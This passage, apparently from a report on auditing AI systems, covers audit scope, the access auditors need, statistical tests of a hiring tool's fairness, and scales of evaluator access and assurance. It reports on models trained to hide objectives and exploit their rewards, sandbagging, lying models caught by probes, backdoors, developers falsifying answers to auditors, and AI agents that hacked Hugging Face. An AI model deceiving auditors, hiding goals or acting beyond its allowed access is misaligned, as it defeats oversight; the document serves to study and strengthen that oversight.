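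The Barcelona data also show that findings can go out of date without any known change to the software. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, and the agency had no record of retraining a model or intervening deliberately. Shortlisting rates had fallen for both sexes, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy, so the smaller gap may not mean the process had become fairer.

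Brundage and colleagues expect that effective risk management will need to combine audits of frontier developers with checks for particular sectors and assessments of how systems behave where organisations use them. They add that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. This is plausible for claims about how the product will behave in new situations or after an attack, but too strict for some narrower claims. For example, an employer can test a hiring tool on past applicants and see how it ranks them, even if no one has audited the model. The test can't show why the tool ranked them that way or whether the next version will do the same.

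The company is a good unit for judging the overall risk that a developer creates. It can be a poor unit for judging whether a hiring decision is fair, because most of the developer's activities are irrelevant to that decision and the hiring process also involves a vendor, an agency and an employer. Treating the developer as representative of the whole supply chain would also be an abstraction error.

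### What research on integration covers

If faults arise where parts or organisations meet, auditors need methods for examining those points. Davis and colleagues looked for such methods in a *scoping review*, a survey that maps what researchers have written on a subject. The phrase "system integration audit" is too rare in AI research to search for directly, so in November 2024 they searched six academic databases for documents in which terms for AI appeared near "audit" or "auditor". They found 4,182 documents and added 77 from their own collections. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, they screened the rest for audits that covered how parts or systems work together, not just the model, and only 58 documents remained.

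These audits look at three kinds of connection. The first is between components of one system, as when the parser passes a work history to the model. The second is between a system and its surroundings, as when a recruiter acts on a ranking. The third is between one AI system and another, such as a general-purpose model and the hiring product built on it.

This last kind of connection matters most in a supply chain and has received the least attention. Fewer than 30% of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems (those that handle, say, both text and images). Those that did usually covered the assessment of the upstream model and the downstream use separately, and providers and integrators rarely worked together to trace problems between the two. The review also found few measures designed for integration. Six documents included measures of compatibility,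 such as whether software versions matched. Five included measures of completeness, such as whether an audit covered all the settings in which people used the system, and four included measures of who had authority to oversee or override it.

A paper with "system" in its title doesn't necessarily examine the whole system either. One of the papers was meant to audit systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but it reported only measures of the model, such as its sensitivity.

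Developers took part in 47% of the audits, specialists in the field of use in 45%, end users in 40% and outside vendors in 26%. In 65.5% of the documents (38 of 58), people in several roles shared the work of oversight. In one such audit of software for reading medical scans, a radiologist and a data scientist had to review together every case in which the AI had failed, since neither could have judged the failures as well alone. But joint audits often left it unclear who led the work and who was responsible for the conclusion, and most participants were not independent of the organisation being audited.

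The figure of 65.5% is the share of publications that dealt with joint audits, not the share of AI audits in practice that are joint. By coincidence, the same share of publications proposed or outlined an approach instead of applying an existing one, so at least 18 of the 38 documents on joint audits must have done so too. The search was limited to documents in English and favoured academic work, so it probably missed many audits by companies and community groups, as Davis and colleagues acknowledge. Confidential audits would not appear, and the review covers almost nothing from the past two years. It can show which methods researchers have described and where they have left gaps, but not how often auditors use those methods or whether they work. Davis and colleagues recommend studying practitioners directly to find out.

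### Putting the unit in writing

Before work starts, the auditor and the company should agree on a written description of the unit, and the final report should repeat it with any changes. For the hiring tool it would cover at least these points:

- **Versions:** the exact version of the model, the parser and the product, the dates of testing, and how the auditor confirmed that customers use the same versions.
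- **Settings:** the instructions to the model, filters, scoring formula, job description and cut-off, including any that differ between customers.
- **Tools:** the databases, search functions and other software that the system can reach, and what it may do with them.
- **Users:** who operates the system, for which tasks, whom its results affect, and which groups the auditor will report on separately.
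- **Exclusions:** the products, stages, risks and records that the auditor did not examine, with the reason for each, such as lack of time or a refusal of access.
- **Expiry:** the changes that would make the findings unreliable, such as a new model version or a different cut-off, and who must tell the auditor about them.

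## How much access an audit question requires

Once an auditor and a company have agreed on the unit, they have to agree on how much of it the auditor may see. Companies usually want to give less access than auditors ask for, because access can expose trade secrets and personal data. In 2021, Google told the European Union in comments on its draft AI law that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs (quoted by Casper and colleagues).

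### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues took the opposite view in 2024, arguing that black-box access and a few documents, such as model cards (short summaries of a model), are insufficient for a rigorous audit. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied on these until then.

An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out. If 3,000 random queries produce no failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 queries of that kind would produce one. This is little help against a *backdoor*, a behaviour someone has planted in a model to appear only after a secret trigger, because random queries will almost never contain the trigger.

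White-box access also gives the auditor *gradients*, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. The auditor can use them to search for harmful inputs instead of guessing. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. An auditor needs to be able to fine-tune the model to check how easily that happens. A developer that knows the black-box tests may also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

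The need for gradients is a weaker argument for white-box access than it looks. Casper and colleagues note that people developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, on open models and then tried them on the closed ones. This shows that white-box methods are powerful, but also that an auditor with only black-box access to a model can get some of the benefit by working on open models first.

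Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called black-box access, the ability to query a trained model, the minimum for a meaningful audit. They compared four things that a company could open to an auditor: its training data, its training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its design without the weights), and the trained model. The same data, procedure or design can lead to very different models, so only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system that people will use. Querying is the weakest way to examine that model, but it reveals few secrets, works before release, and lets auditors reuse the same test after a developer redesigns the model.

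Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working methods. In their example, Facebook's news feed formula counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like" around 2017. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the formula or drop it.

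The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both research teams want auditors to be able to query the system, and both accept that some questions need more access. They differ on the default. Casper and colleagues recommend deeper access wherever people want more scrutiny, and many of their examples are rare, worst-case failures. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need to see the whole development process, and they value tests that work on many systems. In the hiring example, Cen and Alur's approach suits a comparison of men's and women's selection rates but would be a poor way to look for a backdoor.

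### An audit as a hypothesis test

To decide when an auditor needs more than black-box access, Cen and Alur borrow a method from statistics. The auditor first turns the requirement into a number, *g*, that is zero or less if the system complies. Suppose a standard allows the selection rates of men and women to differ by at most ten percentage points. Then:

g = |men's selection rate − women's selection rate| − 0.10

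The auditor now has two hypotheses, that the tool complies (g ≤ 0) and that it doesn't (g > 0). One is the *null hypothesis*, which the auditor keeps unless the evidence against it is strong.

Whether the auditor presumes compliance or non-compliance determines who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, someone has to prove a violation, and the company gains by handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company has to prove that its tool stays within the limit, so it has a reason to supply evidence. Cen and Alur compare the auditor's starting assumption to a legal presumption, and think the right choice may vary with the context.

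New York City's rules for hiring tools call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't name a null hypothesis. A statistical test can reject a null hypothesis but can't confirm one. So if an auditor takes compliance as the null hypothesis and the tool is perfectly fair, collecting more data won't produce the significant result the rules seem to demand, except as a false positive.

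The auditor also has to settle how often the audit may wrongly fail a compliant system, how to reach a verdict from the evidence, and what to assume about the evidence, for example that the test résumés resemble those of real applicants. Cen and Alur argue that once these are settled, working out what evidence the audit needs is a statistical problem. If a compliant system and a non-compliant one would produce the same evidence, collecting more of that evidence won't help, and the auditor needs another kind of access. For an audit of selection rates, they see no clear need for more than black-box access and knowledge of who applies. Checking whether a model has "unlearned" data it was supposed to forget may require more access.

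The method is harder to apply when an audit covers many properties. If an auditor runs twenty independent tests on a fair tool, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. An auditor should therefore choose the tests in advance and report all of them.

### How many applicants a comparison needs

Suppose the hiring tool selects 30% of the men and 24% of the women in a sample. The gap is six points, and the women's rate is exactly 80% of the men's. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error on such a gap is:

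margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and n is the number of applicants in each group. With 50 men and 50 women, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.3924/50), or about 17 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points in the women's favour to 23 points in the men's. Under the ten-point standard, the tool would pass if the auditor presumed compliance and fail if the auditor presumed non-compliance.

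To reduce the margin to three points, the auditor needs 0.3924 × (1.96/0.03)², or about 1,675 applicants in each group. The plausible range is then three to nine points, and the tool meets the standard regardless of who bears the burden of proof. Halving the margin requires four times as many applicants.

Many employers will never have 3,350 suitable applicants. New York's rules reduce the number further, because they don't let auditors infer an applicant's sex or race if the applicant didn't state it. Black-box access would help, because the auditor could submit more résumés, provided they represent the people who apply. The auditor would learn nothing about other applicants by submitting the same fifty again. Access to the model's weights would not help, because the formula doesn't use them.

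An auditor can also learn more from each query by choosing it based on earlier answers. Cen and Alur point out that this improves the chance of detecting a violation without raising the false alarm rate. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applied the idea to fairness audits of language models. In two case studies, its method needed substantially fewer queries than three simpler sampling methods.

### Measuring what access is worth

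Most audit questions have no ready formula for the access they need. Goyal, Cen and Ho therefore set out to measure it in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose the property that the auditor wants to measure, such as a gap between two groups.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor measures it.
3. Build a *probe*, a small neural network that turns what the auditor can see into an estimate. It learns from examples for which the researchers know the right answer.
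4. List the auditor's resources and several amounts of each.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of these amounts.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw lines through the combinations that score equally well.

If a line connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, the auditor can substitute more queries for deeper access, or the reverse. The method is for researchers, because applying it requires every level of access and the right answers. Auditors would use the results.

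Goyal, Cen and Ho varied model access, data and compute. The lowest level of model access includes only the final output. The next adds the model's confidence in that output, and further levels add the hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output) one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the size of the probe.

They scored the fairness estimates by their average error and the two detection tasks by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

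| Task | Models audited | Deeper access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe is large enough | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detect falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Help up to about 100 per model | Rarely helps |
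| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less | Add 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

#### The fairness gap

In the fairness task, each classifier made a yes-or-no decision from five numbers, one of which indicated group membership. The researchers trained some classifiers to favour one group and others to treat both alike. The probe had to estimate the gap between the two groups' average results from between 4 and 100 queries and the model's answers to them. Access to the hidden layers helped little because the gap is a property of the outputs.

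The benefit of a larger probe may come partly from the method. With 100 queries, the probe received thousands of numbers, and the smallest probes had layers only one or two units wide. A real auditor could subtract one group's average from the other's without training anything.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, found much the same in another setting. They trained a small network to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, using records that left out many deaths of women farmers over 65. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find the group whose risk the network underestimated. When it had a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all three runs where it could see the weights and all three where it could only query the network.

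With the weights but no such tool, GPT-6 Astra found the group in at most two of three runs, and with a minimal instruction it declined to answer. Only repairing the network required the weights, and GPT-6 Astra did that less well than a simple script. These were tiny simulated networks with a simple kind of bias, so the result may not carry over to a commercial hiring product.

#### Falsified answers

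The second task was to detect a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a system provider might recognise an auditor's query about a woman's résumé and return the score for a similar résumé from a man. In the experiment, the developer chose the closest input for which the model gave the opposite decision with similar confidence.

The probe did no better than chance when it saw only the decisions, however many queries it had. A false "yes" looks just like a true one, so honest and dishonest companies produce the same evidence. The hidden layers helped because they still carried traces of the input the model had actually processed. The layer nearest the input added 0.05 even when the probe already had all the others.

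This qualifies an earlier claim by Cen, who co-wrote both papers. Cen and Alur wrote that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice, although they also listed protection against manipulation as future work. The guarantee fails if the company controls the channel that delivers the answers.

Without access to hidden layers, a real auditor could still send the same résumés through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers. The experiment didn't allow this. A developer could also try to falsify the hidden layers. Goyal, Cen and Ho expect that to be harder, but an auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to detect it.

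#### Lies

The third task used existing transcripts in which a user asks a language model whether a statement is true. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

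Adding one hidden layer raised the average AUROC more than using 30 times as many transcripts did. The average was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. The AUROC from the text of the reply alone was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more data could make up for missing hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

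The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. It was close to chance for one kind, in which a model changes its answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. More training data made these results slightly worse on average, and so did deeper access for some kinds of lies. The probes may have learned to detect the effect of an order to deceive, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason. On Llama, the drop was smallest for the one new kind of lie in which the model's instructions could also include an order to lie.

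In the results on lies, "first hidden layer" means the layer nearest the output, which is the first to become visible to the auditor. In the results on falsified answers, it means the layer nearest the input. An auditor who asks a company for "the first layer" should say which end to count from.

#### How far the results reach

The classifiers were tiny and their data was synthetic. The language models were much larger, but they were open models, and the researchers tested them on only one audit question. The scale of access also ended at the hidden layers, so the experiments did not test access to fine-tuning, gradients or training data, which is much of what Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have.

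The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method might score higher. But the charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their scores on the test data, so an auditor with a single attempt should expect somewhat lower scores. The direction of the results is more useful than the exact numbers. Goyal, Cen and Ho conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of question.

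### Finding what a model conceals

Auditors can check averages and single replies fairly easily. It is harder to find out whether a model has an aim or habit that it denies, especially if they don't know what to look for. Researchers study this with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden trait and others try to discover it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a much-cited game in which teams audited a model trained to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access failed. This supports the case for deeper access, but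 only one team had to work without it. The comparison also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered, because the successful team had both.

Black-box methods have done better in later experiments. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's sex. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret. In all three settings, one of the most effective techniques was a black-box one called *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. Reading the model's internals also helped, but less.

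In a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of an open model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten final guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

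The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool. In that tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's activations helped with some models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. On models with the strongest training against confession, these tools lowered success by almost four percentage points on average.

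One reason is that a tool can produce real evidence that the investigator misreads. When the agent pushed a model's activations towards honesty, the model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed false leads. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the best, so a stronger investigator might have made better use of the same access. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention another auditing game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

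Some of these "black-box" techniques need more than a product's chat window. Many products don't let a customer write the start of the model's answer or switch off the conversation format. An auditor of the hiring tool who can only upload résumés has even less access than the agent had with ordinary chat. A contract that promises "black-box access" should therefore specify which interface the auditor will get and how many queries they can make.

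Even the best tool missed the hidden behaviour in more than four runs out of ten. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. An auditor who looks for hidden behaviour and finds none can report that result, but can't conclude that the model has none.

For lies, the most recent evidence favours access to internals. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and these probes did carry over to new settings. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained on only one kind of lie, so the figure of 0.67 may reflect narrow training data more than a limit of the method.

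In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, and one of them was lying. A reader couldn't tell from the text which one, but a probe that read the activations separated the two replies with an AUROC of 0.995. Other questions might still have exposed the goal through black-box access.

Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. At the threshold used in this test, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest replies. If it performed equally well on 100,000 replies, of which 100 were lies, it would flag 94 lies and about 3,000 honest replies. Those flags could help an auditor choose what to investigate, but they would be a poor basis for accusing a company or a model of lying.

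### Matching access to the question

These results suggest the following starting points for the hiring tool, assuming the auditor also knows which version and settings the customers use.

| Question | Access to start with | What to request if that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool select men and women at similar rates? | Black-box access and enough representative applicants | Records from similar employers, with results kept separate |
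| Which group of applicants does it treat worst? | Black-box access, many queries and computing power | Applicant data that distinguishes smaller groups |
| Are the answers sent to the auditor genuine? | A customer's account, for comparison | Logs and hidden layers, including those nearest the input |
| Does the model have a preference that it conceals? | An interface that allows prefilling and plain text | Activations and training data |
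| Would its safeguards survive further training? | Permission to fine-tune a copy | The developer's own fine-tuning code and test results |
| Where did a known bias come from? | Training data, design records and interviews | White-box access, to test possible causes |

If a company refuses a request for access, the auditor can consider whether more queries or data would answer the same question. They probably would if the question is about selection rates, but the auditor could use them to detect falsified answers only if they came by a route that the company doesn't control. If nothing can replace the missing access, the auditor should limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports, for instance that the tool met the standard on the answers that the provider supplied.

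## Levels of access and assurance for outside auditors

Two papers from January 2026 offer scales for describing audits of frontier AI. One scale, AL1 to AL3, grades what a developer gives an outside evaluator. The other, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grades how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood co-wrote both papers, but the numbers on the two scales don't correspond.

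### What an evaluator receives: AL1 to AL3

The access levels come from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They cover one part of an audit, testing whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information about the model, and time separately because a developer can give auditors plenty of one but little of another.

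| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, versions saved during training, a version never trained to refuse, the model's written reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, probabilities of possible words, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
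| Training data | Topics included and excluded, intended behaviour, areas covered by safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents, how staff selected and filtered the data |
| Deployment | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Tool configurations, settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that lets the model act in steps |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
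| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and error rates of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No higher minimum | More than 20 business days |

The three kinds of access affect one another. Extra documents are of little use to an evaluator who has only a few days to read them. Word probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because they give a precise estimate from fewer samples. But one kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor is very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has the whole training set.

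The short labels are less exact than the table. Charnock and colleagues summarise AL1 as "minimal information", yet it includes details of the filters that they elsewhere class as "substantial". They describe AL2 as allowing a longer evaluation, but its minimum is the same 20 days. They also label AL2 "grey-box", but the table doesn't list activations for it, which other definitions of grey-box access include.

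### The link to the EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Fortune (2026) calls a kind of blueprint for complying with the AI Act, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. This is their reading, not the European Commission's, and they warn that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

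The time requirement is the best-supported part of Charnock and colleagues' reading, because the Code itself says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Other parts are inferred. For example, the Code requires developers to give outsiders the least safeguarded versions of a model, and the model's written reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are probably similar.

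The paper relies on precedent for AL2. Developers had let outsiders fine-tune a model, see word probabilities or study its filters, but these examples come from different projects, so they don't show that any one evaluator had full AL2 access. For AL3, the paper found no case of an outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model, but it could survey only public information, and confidential arrangements may have gone further.

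"Best practice" here is also stricter than what developers commonly did. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week or less, which is too short to meet AL1 regardless of what else they received.

### How far to trust the conclusion: AAL-1 to AAL-4

An *assurance level* is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, together with the assumptions the auditor didn't test. It isn't a safety rating because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

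Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to the company as well as its models. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can reveal mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to reveal fraud. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to deal with deliberate deception too. The researchers call their cost figures loose estimates with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | Who audits | Rough cost | Readiness forecast, January 2026 |
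|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One organisation or small team | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Accredited lead auditor, perhaps with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors, with a body overseeing them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
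| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At **AAL-1**, the auditor can query several versions of one system, switch its filters off, and see a few internal documents. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, makes some attempts to defeat the safeguards, and interviews key staff. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Because the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, they can't detect hidden systems, intentional concealment, abilities that take skill to bring out, or a gap between written policy and what staff do.

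**AAL-2** adds grey-box access to the key systems, samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews across departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, looks for *sandbagging* (a model deliberately doing badly on a test), and checks that customers are using the model under audit. The auditor might then conclude that they had reproduced the company's test results and that the company had followed its own release rule. These conclusions assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor, who could still miss problems in unsampled areas, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud.

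An auditor at **AAL-3** has white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring runs throughout, and the auditor reviews major decisions as managers make them. The auditor could account for all of the company's computing power and so conclude that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. Someone who tampered with the monitoring equipment, or several parties acting together, might still deceive the auditor. Funding for the audit must come from a source other than the audited company.

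**AAL-4** borrows from arms control, and might one day be used to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China. Inspectors arrive at short notice, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and use hardware that can prove what software it is running. They could confirm whether a company had kept to limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even if it had tried to cheat. They still could not detect a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

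The two scales differ even at their lowest levels. The three-week test in the AAL-1 example lasts about 15 working days, which is too short for AL1. Yet AAL-1 includes the model's raw scores for possible words, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. The scales also differ at the top. An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model for two months and still learn nothing about the company's other models, so this deep access would provide little assurance about the company.

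### The forecasts and what had happened by late 2026

Brundage and colleagues made their forecasts conditional on investment. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of 2026, but the engagements that most resemble it were not announced until November 2026.

In a programme OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*), four outside organisations work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive their developers. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. They will look at training, testing and the models that OpenAI's staff use. Another, the non-profit lab Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment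 Pilot with OpenAI*).

Apollo's pilot lasts as long as an AAL-2 audit and examines more than the finished model, but it covers one kind of risk and has agreed limits on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that access under the programme appeared much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators.

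AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, but in September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* was still proposing a body that could accredit them. On a strict reading, the AAL-2 forecast was too optimistic.

Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 looks unlikely, because it requires years of work and the authority to examine anything. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published an independent review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which an AAL-3 auditor would have been free to investigate.

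### AEF-1: minimum working conditions

Even an evaluator with deep access may not be free to report what they find. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum (a group of evaluation organisations), sets minimum working conditions for evaluators instead of levels. It can apply alongside either scale.

Charnock and colleagues report that AEF-1 requires evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. It also recommends giving them, where relevant, the system's standing instructions, information on training, earlier internal test results and known vulnerabilities. Its independence clauses bar the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances, and require the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists early uses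 of AEF-1 by Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The letter's conditions for evaluators who work inside a company include protection from retaliation and access equal to that of highly privileged employees.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman identifies several gaps in AEF-1's independence rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they left such a job last month or hope to get one. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the checklist question was "No". METR reported the talks on its disclosure page, which Bak-Coleman cites, so readers could learn of the conflict even though the checklist had missed it.

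AEF-1 also doesn't bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though it requires disclosure of a competitor's shareholding. Bak-Coleman mentions Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Evaluators who hope to be invited back also have a reason to be lenient, a harder problem that Bak-Coleman argues AEF-1 can't address. To deal with recent employment, AEF-1 could adopt medical journals' rule that authors disclose ties from the past few years.

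### Choosing a level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They deliberately prescribe no more than that, but their reasons for having levels suggest three things to consider.

*Stakes* are the harm the system could do if its safeguards failed. If the worst outcome is a badly formatted report, even AAL-1 may be excessive.

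The *incentive to deceive* determines which assumptions are reasonable. A company has more reason to hide a bad result if the result would lose it a large contract or its lead over a rival. AAL-1 and AAL-2 can't fully support a decision that would be wrong if the company were lying.

The *harm from a wrong conclusion* depends on what people do with the audit. Even when a model is dangerous, an error does less harm if the audit only supports a small trial that the company can stop at any time than if it supports a worldwide release. Wrongly failing a safe system also does harm.

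Moving from an AAL-1 audit to a $1 million AAL-2 audit adds $400,000 to $700,000. If that reduced the chance of wrongly approving a system by five percentage points, it would be worth the money when a wrong approval costs more than about $8 million to $14 million ($400,000 or $700,000 divided by 0.05). The five points are only an illustration, and the cost of a wrong approval should include harm to people outside the company.

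After choosing the assurance level, the auditor can work out what access each test needs. For dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models and AL2 for significant jumps. AL3 suits the largest jumps, when the decision to release depends on the result.

Suppose a developer adjusts an existing model to follow formatting instructions more reliably and leaves its tools and filters alone. AL1 access and AAL-1 assurance should be enough, but the auditor should still check that the update is minor. They can run the same tests on the old and new versions, including tests of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. If the results differ more between the two versions than between repeated runs of one version, the update needs a closer look.

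A developer that updates its model every few weeks can't realistically wait 20 business days for an audit each time. If an earlier, deeper audit stated the conditions under which its findings would expire, the auditor may only need to check whether the update meets any of them.

**A large jump in capability.** Suppose a new model is far better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software, and a rival is about to release something similar. The stakes and the incentive to deceive are high, and withdrawing the model later would not undo attacks people had already made with it. The auditor should have at least AL2 access, and AL3 if the release depends on the findings.

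Because the company has an incentive to deceive, the audit would ideally be at AAL-3, but that level isn't yet available. The realistic choice is an AAL-2 audit and a more cautious release, such as offering the model only to vetted customers at first. The audit report should state that it assumes the company was honest.

The auditor also needs to start before training ends, partly because an AAL-2 audit takes months. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound because testing a finished model can't prevent harm from earlier versions that staff were already using.

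Neither scale suits the hiring tool from earlier sections. An AAL-1 audit could cost more than a small vendor earns from the product, and tests for cyberattack skills don't measure how the tool ranks women. The employer can still ask the vendor's auditor what they took on trust, which is the question the levels are based on.

### Do the levels create false confidence?

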